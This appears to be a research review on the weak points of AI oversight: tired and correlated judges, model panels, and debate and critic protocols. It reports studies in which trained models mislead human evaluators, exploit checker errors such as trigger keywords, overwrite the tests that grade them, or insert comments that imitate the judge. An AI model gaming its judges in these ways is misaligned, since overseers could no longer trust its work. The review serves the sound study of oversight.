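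The cause is still uncertain, and hunger is a poor explanation. Wu (2026), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction of "Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges"*, re-ran the analysis of a study of courts in India and Pakistan and reproduced its main result. Muslim judges acquitted about 10 per cent more defendants for each extra hour of the daily Ramadan fast. Religious feeling could explain this as well as hunger could, but the result doesn't suggest that hunger generally makes judges harsh. Meier and colleagues also cite a study of asylum judges, who were more likely to grant asylum later in the day.

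### Whether tired judges scatter or lean

Fatigue could affect an overseer's guarantees by making judges careless in no particular direction, which is how Zhang and colleagues model a tiring reviewer. More reviewers or shorter shifts would make up for that. But the parole judges leaned towards refusal late in a session, and every member of a tired panel would share that tendency.

A majority vote makes such a shift worse. Suppose a rested judge would grant a borderline request 60 per cent of the time and a tired judge 30 per cent, and that judges in the same state err independently. A panel of nine rested judges would then grant it 73 per cent of the time, and a panel of nine tired judges 10 per cent. The gap of 30 percentage points between individual judges grows to 63 between panels. If the nine judges heard the cases in different orders, so that each case came early for some and late for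 others, fatigue would affect every case equally, but the panel would still be harsher on average than a rested one.

The direction of the shift probably depends on which choice is the default. For a parole judge, the default is to keep the prisoner in prison. Danziger and colleagues mention German car buyers who, after many choices, accepted more of the manufacturer's preselected features. If an AI system's code goes into use unless a reviewer objects, a tired reviewer may let more bad code through, which weakens soundness. If the code needs her approval first, she may reject more good code, which weakens completeness. An overseer who worries more about bad outputs than lost work should make rejection the default.

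People are unlikely to notice such a shift in themselves. Danziger and colleagues surveyed judges, criminologists and social workers on parole boards and found them unaware that the order of cases made any difference. Meier and colleagues estimate that early release made prisoners less likely to return to prison, so some of the later refusals may have been mistakes even in terms of public safety.

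None of these studies measures how reliable a person is after four hours with one long technical document. A parole judge makes a new decision every few minutes, while someone reviewing an AI system's research might go a whole morning without finding an error and then have to notice a single wrong assumption. The court data support a decline over time in general, but not any particular rate for Zhang and colleagues' model.

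### Advice that every reviewer sees

An AI system's recommendation, or a bug that an AI critic has invented, can have the same effect as the prosecutor's demand if the whole panel reads it before deciding. Relying too much on automated advice can harm a panel's judgment even more than a single reviewer's, because it can lead otherwise independent people to make the same error.

Shared advice can make reviewers' errors correlated even while it makes each reviewer more accurate. Suppose nine reviewers, working alone, would each err independently on 20 per cent of questions. All nine then see the same advice, which is right 90 per cent of the time, and each has a 50 per cent chance of adopting it on any question. A reviewer's error rate is then 10 per cent when the advice is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong.

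| | Without advice | With the same advice for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer wrong | 20% | 15% |
| Majority of nine wrong | 2.0% | 7.4% |

An experiment that measured only individual accuracy would show that the advice helped, but the panel would make almost four times as many errors, nearly all on questions where the advice was wrong. Each reviewer ignores the advice half the time, so these reviewers are not especially gullible. The overseer could avoid much of the harm by collecting the reviewers' verdicts before showing them the advice, or by counting the advice as one more vote. Either way, each reviewer's accuracy would improve less, which would matter more if there were only one reviewer.

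### Language models as judges

Some lawyers have used the parole study to argue for AI in the courts, on the grounds that software doesn't get hungry. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, warns against this use of the study. Replacing a human panel with several language models creates a different problem, because the models' errors are strongly correlated.

Kohli gave the sentence puzzles to nine models from seven developers. Each model disagreed with the human majority on about a third of the 1,000 items in the main set. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. The majority vote was right 72.0 per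 cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent if the models had voted independently.

The obvious remedies did little. When Kohli kept only one model from each developer, the effective number of votes fell to 1.9. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Better methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy. Differences in question difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the gap.

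Panels of models can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 model configurations to check product labels for online shops, and the panel beat every individual judge in it, but it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The errors of two configurations from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for different families, so adding another model family helped more than adding another prompt.

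More capable models don't seem to be more independent. Hossain and colleagues asked language models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference answers. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. At those rates, when one of the three is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time. Their majority was right 93.3 per cent of the time, while three equally accurate independent judges would have reached about 98 per cent.

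Part of that correlation could come from mistakes in the reference answers. If the references were wrong on 4 per cent of questions, and three judges each made independent errors on another 4 per cent, the judges' errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.46, because all three would usually be marked wrong wherever the reference was wrong. This matters most for very accurate judges, since mistakes in the references make up a larger share of their apparent errors. On a second set of questions, about safety, the three models agreed with the reference only 71 per cent of the time, and the correlation was 0.60.

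Adding weaker models made the panel more independent but not always more accurate. On the first set of questions, the errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. A mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes on those questions, compared with 1.4 for the three frontier models, but its majority was right slightly less often, at 91.5 per cent. On the safety questions, the mixed panel's majority was right more often, at 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0 per cent for the three frontier models.

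People seem to share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human answers to the same puzzles are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. At those correlations, even a very large crowd would be worth no more than about 6 to 12 independent votes. But Kohli treated the people who answered as interchangeable and took the majority of the 100 human answers as correct. If 60 of the 100 people misread a sentence the same way, their reading becomes the reference answer, and the 40 who understood it count as wrong.

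## Whether training and search find the judge's errors

The judges in the last section made their mistakes without anyone trying to cause them. An AI system trained to win approval could lead judges to make many more, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward, including a convincing mistake. In experiments with no opponent to warn the judge, some models found a judge's errors within a few dozen training steps, while others barely exploited known ones.

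### Models trained on human approval

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a sample of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder for people to reject.

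The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the second, a model wrote a program for a difficult coding problem. Ten computing students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

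The researchers trained the reading model with one of two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two very simple tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests of their own.

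| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly increased how often the models' answers were correct. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. Laziness can't explain it either, because the evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones. The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The trained programming model wrote programs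 that were harder to read, and its faulty programs more often passed the evaluators' own tests.

On the reading task, training raised the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers from below one half to above it, so a majority vote would increase these errors instead of reducing them. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and nine evaluators erred independently, their majority would accept 29 per cent of wrong answers at the first row's pre-training rate and 83 per cent at its post-training rate.

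The evaluators were working at the edge of their ability. Even before the reading model's training, they misjudged more than 40 per cent of its answers, when random guessing would have got half wrong. More time might have helped them a lot. The models were also small and dated from 2023. But nobody told the models to deceive anyone, and what they learned from an imperfect substitute for human judgment carried over to real people. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faulty programs from the model's internal activity, but a method that had detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly did little better than chance on these.

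### Persuasion on contested questions

More recent models are persuasive even without training on a particular audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each listener rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral subject.

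The human persuaders could win prizes, and many had days or weeks to prepare. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they helped choose the statements.

| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
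| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |

The AI systems beat every group by 4.1 to 8.2 points. Of the listeners who began by opposing the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. Among listeners who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

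In the fourth experiment, each listener received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, increased it by 21.3 pence.

Neither result measures how often people accept false, checkable claims. A contested policy question has no agreed right answer, so a listener who changes her mind hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and a donation to a children's charity may be a good decision. The persuaders all argued for the assigned statement, so the experiments can't show whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. Nobody asked the listeners to check anything or paid them for being right. A large shift in opinion is also weak evidence of how often someone would err if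 she only had to compare two times in a conference schedule with the original records.

A secondary finding is more worrying for oversight, because it suggests that people with no other source to consult are bad at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers used an automated system to check the persuaders' factual claims. The share that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. These results are only correlations, and fourteen minutes of chat is a poor setting for checking facts.

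Much of the AI systems' advantage probably came from volume. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to the debaters' message length and typing speed, the systems made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. This somewhat supports Irving and colleagues' suggestion that debaters should make short statements. Even with these limits, though, the systems were as persuasive as the best people in the study.

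### How stronger models change the error rate

Even without training, a system can find a judge's errors by producing several answers and submitting whichever one passes. A false pass becomes more likely with more attempts and with a more capable model.

Two studies of the same programming benchmark seem to disagree. Stroebl and colleagues found that among programs that passed the tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, to 31 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

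A stronger model's passing programs can be wrong less often even when each of its wrong programs is more likely to pass. Suppose a weak model solves 20 per cent of problems and 5 per cent of its wrong programs pass. In total, 24 per cent of its programs pass, and 17 per cent of those are wrong. A strong model solves 90 per cent of problems, and 30 per cent of its wrong programs pass. In total, 93 per cent of its programs pass, and only 3 per cent of those are wrong. A programmer who wants working code is better off with the strong model. But soundness depends on the chance that a wrong program passes, which is six times as high for the strong model.

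An overseer who measures a judge's error rate on an older model's mistakes may underestimate the rate on a newer model's. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect automatic checkers, describes one that worked without reference answers and rejected 68 per cent of a weaker model's wrong answers, but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's.

If the checker gives a score, resetting its pass mark can help. Iyengar tested wrong answers from two models on 19 reward models with a fixed pass mark, and the stronger model's passed more often on 16 of them. When Iyengar reset the pass mark so that 90 per cent of each model's correct answers passed, this happened on only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. But resetting the pass mark requires a sample of answers already known to be correct.

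### Random noise in training

Developers often train models on mathematics and programming with an automatic checker instead of human ratings. The model writes several answers to each problem, the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Suppose the checker makes random errors. It accepts a wrong answer with probability f and rejects a right one with probability g. Right answers earn 1 − g on average and wrong answers earn f, so the difference is

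J = 1 − f − g.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses how J affects training. If J is positive, the model still learns, but more slowly. If J is zero, it learns nothing useful, and if J is negative, it gets worse. With f = 0.2 and g = 0.1, J is 0.7, so the model learns at roughly 70 per cent of its normal speed.

Training can tolerate less accurate reviewers than a majority vote can. Suppose reviewers accept 60 per cent of wrong answers and 90 per cent of right ones. A large panel deciding by majority would accept nearly every wrong answer. But a model could still learn from those reviewers' verdicts, because J is 0.3 and right answers therefore earn more reward on average.

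Experiments partly confirm this. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, which reduced J to 0.2. The model's score on competition mathematics still rose from 5 to 72 per cent, compared with 76 per cent with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent. The type of error matters too. With J fixed at 0.3, a model trained on programming problems scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. With a perfect checker it scored 20.8.

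If developers know f and g, they can adjust the training to compensate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) developed two such corrections, and estimated g during training by sending some rejected answers to another checker. Gupta and Joshi report that one of these corrections later failed in a different setting, even with the true error rates. The wrong reference answers in that setting matched mistakes the model tended to make, so the noise was no longer random.

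*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has a similar limit. Its experiments on programming problems drew new artificial errors each time the model returned to a problem, so they don't cover a checker that keeps making the same errors.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with persistent ones by adding both to a perfect checker. They trained models to do arithmetic with long decimals, where the correct answer is always known.

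Random errors mostly just delayed learning, even at a rate of 50 per cent. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format also mostly just delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format. Wrongly accepting nearly correct answers did more damage. Within about 50 steps, the checker was accepting almost every answer, and the model stopped improving.

In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen keyword. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 86 per cent with a perfect checker, 64 per cent with one keyword, and less than 1 per cent with another. The models adopted a whole style of answering that went with the keyword, rather than simply inserting it into their usual answers, and in the worst case that style produced wrong results.

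Such an error can be very rare before training. Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of its answers right, and one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that always makes the checker accept it. The checker wrongly accepts only 0.1 per cent of wrong answers, so it looks far better than a checker with a random error rate of 20 per cent. But an answer with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, while other answers average 0.4. If each training step raises the odds of using the phrase by a tenth, half of all answers will contain it after about 72 steps.

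Once growth begins, starting from one answer in a million instead of one in a thousand would only double the number of steps. But the model has to produce the phrase first. Egashira and colleagues drew 256 answers per step, so a phrase in one answer in a thousand would turn up about every four steps, and a phrase in one answer in a million about every 3,900. Rarity therefore protects a judge mainly while the errors are too rare to turn up in training at all.

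In one experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers planted eight biases in an AI judge. Models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. In another experiment, which used an AI judge with no planted bias, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly because the model found that the judge accepted empty answers. Retraining the judge on the errors the researchers had found prevented these collapses. A new search still found other errors, and exploiting them fooled the retrained judge between 9 and 31 per cent of the time.

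Learned reward models have the same weakness. After enough training, the reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. One model in the survey trained on scores from a learned grader of reasoning steps, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71 to 31 per cent. In another study, 43 per cent of a model's gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers, so the grader had been rewarding the wording as well as the reasoning. A better judge doesn't always solve the problem. Models trained against a judge that reasons before deciding also learned to fool the stronger judge that researchers used as their standard of truth.

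### Faulty tests that did little harm

Some persistent errors have much milder effects. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Chuyifei Zhang trained a small model on 250 simple programming tasks, with five runs of 400 steps for each of two sets of tests. The original set had about three tests per task and accepted some wrong programs, while the other had about a hundred. The training was otherwise identical.

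The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. An audit confirmed that 48 per cent of the programs that passed only because of the weak tests had real bugs. These programs' share of the reward did not grow during training. On new tasks, the models trained on the stronger tests did only 0.2 percentage points better, and a difference of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. Two other small models gave similar results.

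A likely reason is that each weak set of tests accepted different bugs. Finding a bug that passes on one task doesn't help a model pass the next, whereas a keyword works on every question. The model was also making the same mistakes before training, so it seems not to have learned new ways to pass.

Human weaknesses are probably more like the keyword. If people trust a consistent argument with evidence that looks solid, that style will work on many questions. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reading model learned a style that worked on questions and evaluators it hadn't seen. Other weaknesses may be tied to a single topic and much harder for training to exploit.

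The experiment used models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A larger model might learn to look for the gaps in each set of tests. Models also differ in whether they learn to exploit the same opportunity. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, eight models could earn reward by overwriting the program that tested them, but only two learned to do it.

### Rewarding answers that are correct and convincing

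Training a model to convince a judge can also make its answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of model in turn on problems with known solutions. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover was rewarded for incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier.

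As training went on, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier, a small model, became harder to fool. When people with limited time checked solutions from successive stages of training, they became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. Both provers' skill at convincing the small model carried over to people.

The two provers differ only in whether correctness or incorrectness earns the reward. Training on approval alone rewards both skills, because

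P(accepted) = P(correct and accepted) + P(wrong and accepted).

The helpful prover is rewarded only for the first term, and the sneaky prover only for the second. A model trained on approval increases whichever term is easier to increase.

On a hard task, a model may well find it easier to win approval by making its wrong answers more convincing than by getting more answers right. Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. The judge then approves 55 per cent of its answers. If the model made all its right answers clear enough for the judge to accept, its approval rate would rise by only 3 percentage points. If it instead made its wrong answers convincing enough for the judge to accept 65 per cent of them, the rate would rise by 17.5 points. To gain that much by solving more questions,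 the model would have to raise its accuracy from 30 to 65 per cent.

A helpful prover would earn no extra reward for making its wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues also have evidence for this. When they trained models on whether answers were correct, accuracy improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often than after training on approval.

The outcome depends on whether the reward includes a check of correctness that the prover can't influence. If the only evidence of correctness is the judge's verdict, "correct and accepted" means the same as "accepted", and the helpful prover is rewarded only for the judge's approval. Developers have an independent check for problems with known answers. They would have to hope that a prover that learns to argue clearly and honestly on those problems will do the same on questions that need human oversight because nobody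 knows the answer.

An occasional independent check may not be enough. According to Gupta and Joshi, a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Preventing a collapse took one at every second step, and even then the model kept using the keyword. Choosing where to check can make a limited number of checks more effective. In another study, models trained on their own majority answers. Correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

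Even when training of this kind succeeds, it improves completeness more than soundness. It helps people recognise a correct solution from a prover that learned to be clear. But soundness also has to hold against the sneaky prover, and people became worse at checking that prover's solutions.

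## Whether an opposing debater or critic protects the judge

In the training experiments of the last section, no opponent pointed out a model's bad arguments to the judge. Debate adds a second AI system that is rewarded for doing so. A judge who would accept a bad argument on her own may reject it once the opponent shows her the flaw. But the opponent can also argue persuasively against a true claim, so adding one doesn't guarantee that the judge will decide correctly.

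### What honesty has to achieve

In *Writeup*, an account of human debates at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues state that the theory requires a judge who prefers an honest debater to a dishonest one more than half the time, whatever strategy the dishonest one uses. A debater who wants to win then does best by being honest.

Honesty has to win more often than lying on each question. If honesty wins only 30 per cent of debates on some question, a model that can choose its side wins more often there by lying, however often honesty wins on other questions. Most experiments instead report judges' average accuracy over many questions. Here are three ways to reach an average accuracy of 84 per cent on a hundred questions.

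| How often the honest side wins | Average accuracy | Questions on which lying pays | Accuracy of 51 independent judges voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% on every question | 84% | 0 | over 99.9% |
| 90% on 90 questions, 30% on 10 | 84% | 10 | 90% |
| Always on 84 questions, never on 16 | 84% | 16 | 84% |

Only the first row meets the condition, but a much lower average could meet it too. If the honest side won 58 per cent of the time on every question, a panel of about 1,100 independent judges would almost never be wrong.

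An average over strategies can mislead in the same way Joan's test score did. If honesty beats three ways of lying 95, 90 and 40 per cent of the time, it wins 75 per cent on average, but a liar that has learned to use the third wins 60 per cent of its debates.

### OpenAI's trials in 2019

Barnes and colleagues used people as both debaters and judges. They took short puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Two debaters who understood the physics argued before judges who did not. One debater defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse answer.

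The researchers first planned to show transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines: the workers' answers before reading anything, and their answers after reading one explanation that might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed, but free-form debates also failed to work reliably with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The researchers then set a target of over 90 per cent accuracy within ten minutes of reading, and changed the rules whenever they found a way for the dishonest side to win. These trials were meant to find failures, so they did not produce an accuracy figure to compare with later ones.

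Dishonest debaters dodged questions, took control of the discussion and used ambiguous words. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over. The debater switched between two meanings of "the iceberg", the ice alone and the ice with the air inside it, depending on which step the opponent attacked. The researchers responded by breaking debates into small claims and letting a debater question a copy of the opponent that hadn't seen the later discussion.

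This helped, but Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose flaw neither side could find. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. Honest arguments were also hard to judge. Two they wrote out had around 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in a step to favour the honest side. They had no fix for the hidden flaws. Prover-estimator debate is a later attempt to solve that problem.

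### Debates about a hidden text

Later experiments gave debaters a more concrete advantage by letting only them, and not the judges, read the story being debated. The experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried debates of one or two turns, with people in every role. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that these debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

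Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) allowed longer debates and hired members of New York University's debate team, who worked several hours a week for several months. Judges could question both debaters, but saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. According to a talk by one of the researchers, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, judges were right about 84 per cent of the time towards the end of the study, about 10 percentage points more than when they questioned a single adviser. The debates also used 68 per cent as many words as the sessions with an adviser. Judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7 per cent of questions. The speaker found this worrying after such an intensive effort, and asked whether some blind spots would survive any amount of training.

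Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly after reading the debates, compared with 60 per cent for people who answered without help.

These are the best results for debate with human judges, but a hidden text makes the honest side's task unusually easy. The judge knows that the quotations are genuine, so one well-chosen sentence can settle the question much as a certificate would. If the debate goes on long enough, the debaters will have quoted the whole story. A judge deciding whether a research plan is safe, though, may have every document in front of her and still not understand them. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges and found that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

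### An adviser who is wrong half the time

The single-adviser setup in Michael and colleagues' study is a common baseline called consultancy, in which one person or model argues for an answer and the judge may ask questions. The researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues note that in consultancies with human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opposing debater would have had a reason to quote that evidence.

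The baseline is a fair test of whether an opponent helps against an adviser that may be lying, but it makes trusting the adviser look worse than it usually is. A judge who always agrees with the adviser is right 50 per cent of the time in the experiment. If a real AI system answered 95 per cent of questions correctly, she would be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent from debate. But she would also accept every wrong answer, while a judge whose accuracy with debate was 84 per cent on each question would accept only 16 per cent of the wrong answers. Debate could therefore be less accurate on average but much better for soundness.

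In a preliminary experiment in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 192 participants answer difficult two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants who only chatted with it were right 69 per cent of the time, and those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73 per cent. These one-turn debates therefore gave no sign of improving on the model's own answers.

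In the main experiment, 106 freelancers read answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. They became more confident even in wrong answers, and research advice from the same model did not improve their results overall. Recchia and colleagues caution that we can learn little about longer debates from such simple protocols.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Two studies tested whether debate could correct judges' existing beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The table shows how often judges were right before and after.

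| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| COVID-19 claims, people with mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Scientific subjects | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five versions of their experiment. About half began with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. Neither copy had access to a hidden text, so the setup was closer to real oversight than the QuALITY experiments.

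Debate improved accuracy significantly, but to a level not far above chance. The group with a single adviser started out more accurate, and the two groups' final scores differed by only 9 points, which could easily be random variation with around a hundred judges in each group. The evidence that debate corrects beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats an adviser in this setting.

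More confident judges were somewhat more likely to be right. Overall, 61.3 per cent of judges who had read a debate were correct. Among the most confident 27.6 per cent, the figure was 75 per cent. Group votes weighted by confidence were correct 65.3 per cent of the time. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

Language models were less predictable judges. With no instructed beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after it read debates, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either true or false general beliefs. After the debates, its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent when the beliefs were true and fell from 13 to 8 per cent when they were false. The debates seem to have reinforced the beliefs this judge had been given, whereas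 the human judges as a group moved towards the truth.

Neither study shows whether the honest side wins on each question. Carro and colleagues spread their judges over 100 specific topics, so only a few people judged each one. An average of 57.6 per cent could come from a small advantage for the honest side on every topic, or from a large advantage on some topics and a disadvantage on others.

### Rhetoric that helps either side

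Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tried to mislead judges. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. In some versions, a language model rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment by adding jargon or length, using fallacies, or returning to an early piece of information. The evidence stayed the same, except that the longer speeches included another supporting reason.

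Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, though none was significant on its own.

A shift of this size matters most on close questions. An honest side that would win 55 per cent of the time would drop to about 46 per cent if its opponent alone used such a tactic, so the dishonest side would win more often. An honest side that wins 84 per cent of the time would keep a comfortable lead.

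In their experiment, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to object to the new jargon or fallacies. They also kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six language models towards the rewritten side and moved none away from it. Both choices may make the effect larger than it would be in a live debate. A warning might help, since participants who later identified the rewritten side correctly had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. But only 30 per cent identified it, and people may have been quicker to call a side biased if they had already rejected it.

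Accuracy varied even more with the order of speaking. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of order. However, the order was fixed for each story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke second may have been harder.

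Either way, these results are evidence against honest debaters having a reliable advantage. If judges were right 41 per cent of the time over two stories, they were right less than half the time on at least one of them. The sample is tiny, but it is a direct example of debates that the dishonest side usually won.

### Critics that find flaws and critics that invent them

A critic helps only if the judge accepts its real objections and rejects its invented ones. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people who read a model's critiques of a summary noted about 50 per cent more flaws, but this doesn't show how often a reader would accept a false one. McAleese and colleagues (2024) examined both real and invented bugs in computer code. People working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer invented ones. The people therefore filtered out some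 of the false objections, although the critic had not been trained to persuade them to accept false ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) replaced the human judges with language models. A proposer gave a solution, and a critic chose whether to agree. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post on the same work, adds that letting the two sides reply to each other did not help further.

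These critics were not trained against their judge. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did train a critic against its judge, using language models in every role. One model learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, and a weaker model with fixed weights acted as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

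Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It inserted comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and by 60 per cent of the way through training almost every answer contained them.

A critic largely prevented this. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and remained close to that level. The solver peaked at 72.6 per cent without a critic and reached 77.3 per cent when trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of that gap. Its larger benefit was preventing the later decline. This is the best evidence so far that an opponent can protect a judge during training.

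But it worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs with no limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem. The solver then had nothing to learn from, because right and wrong answers earned the same reward. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but made subtle mistakes harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training will probably lead to fooling the judge by default.

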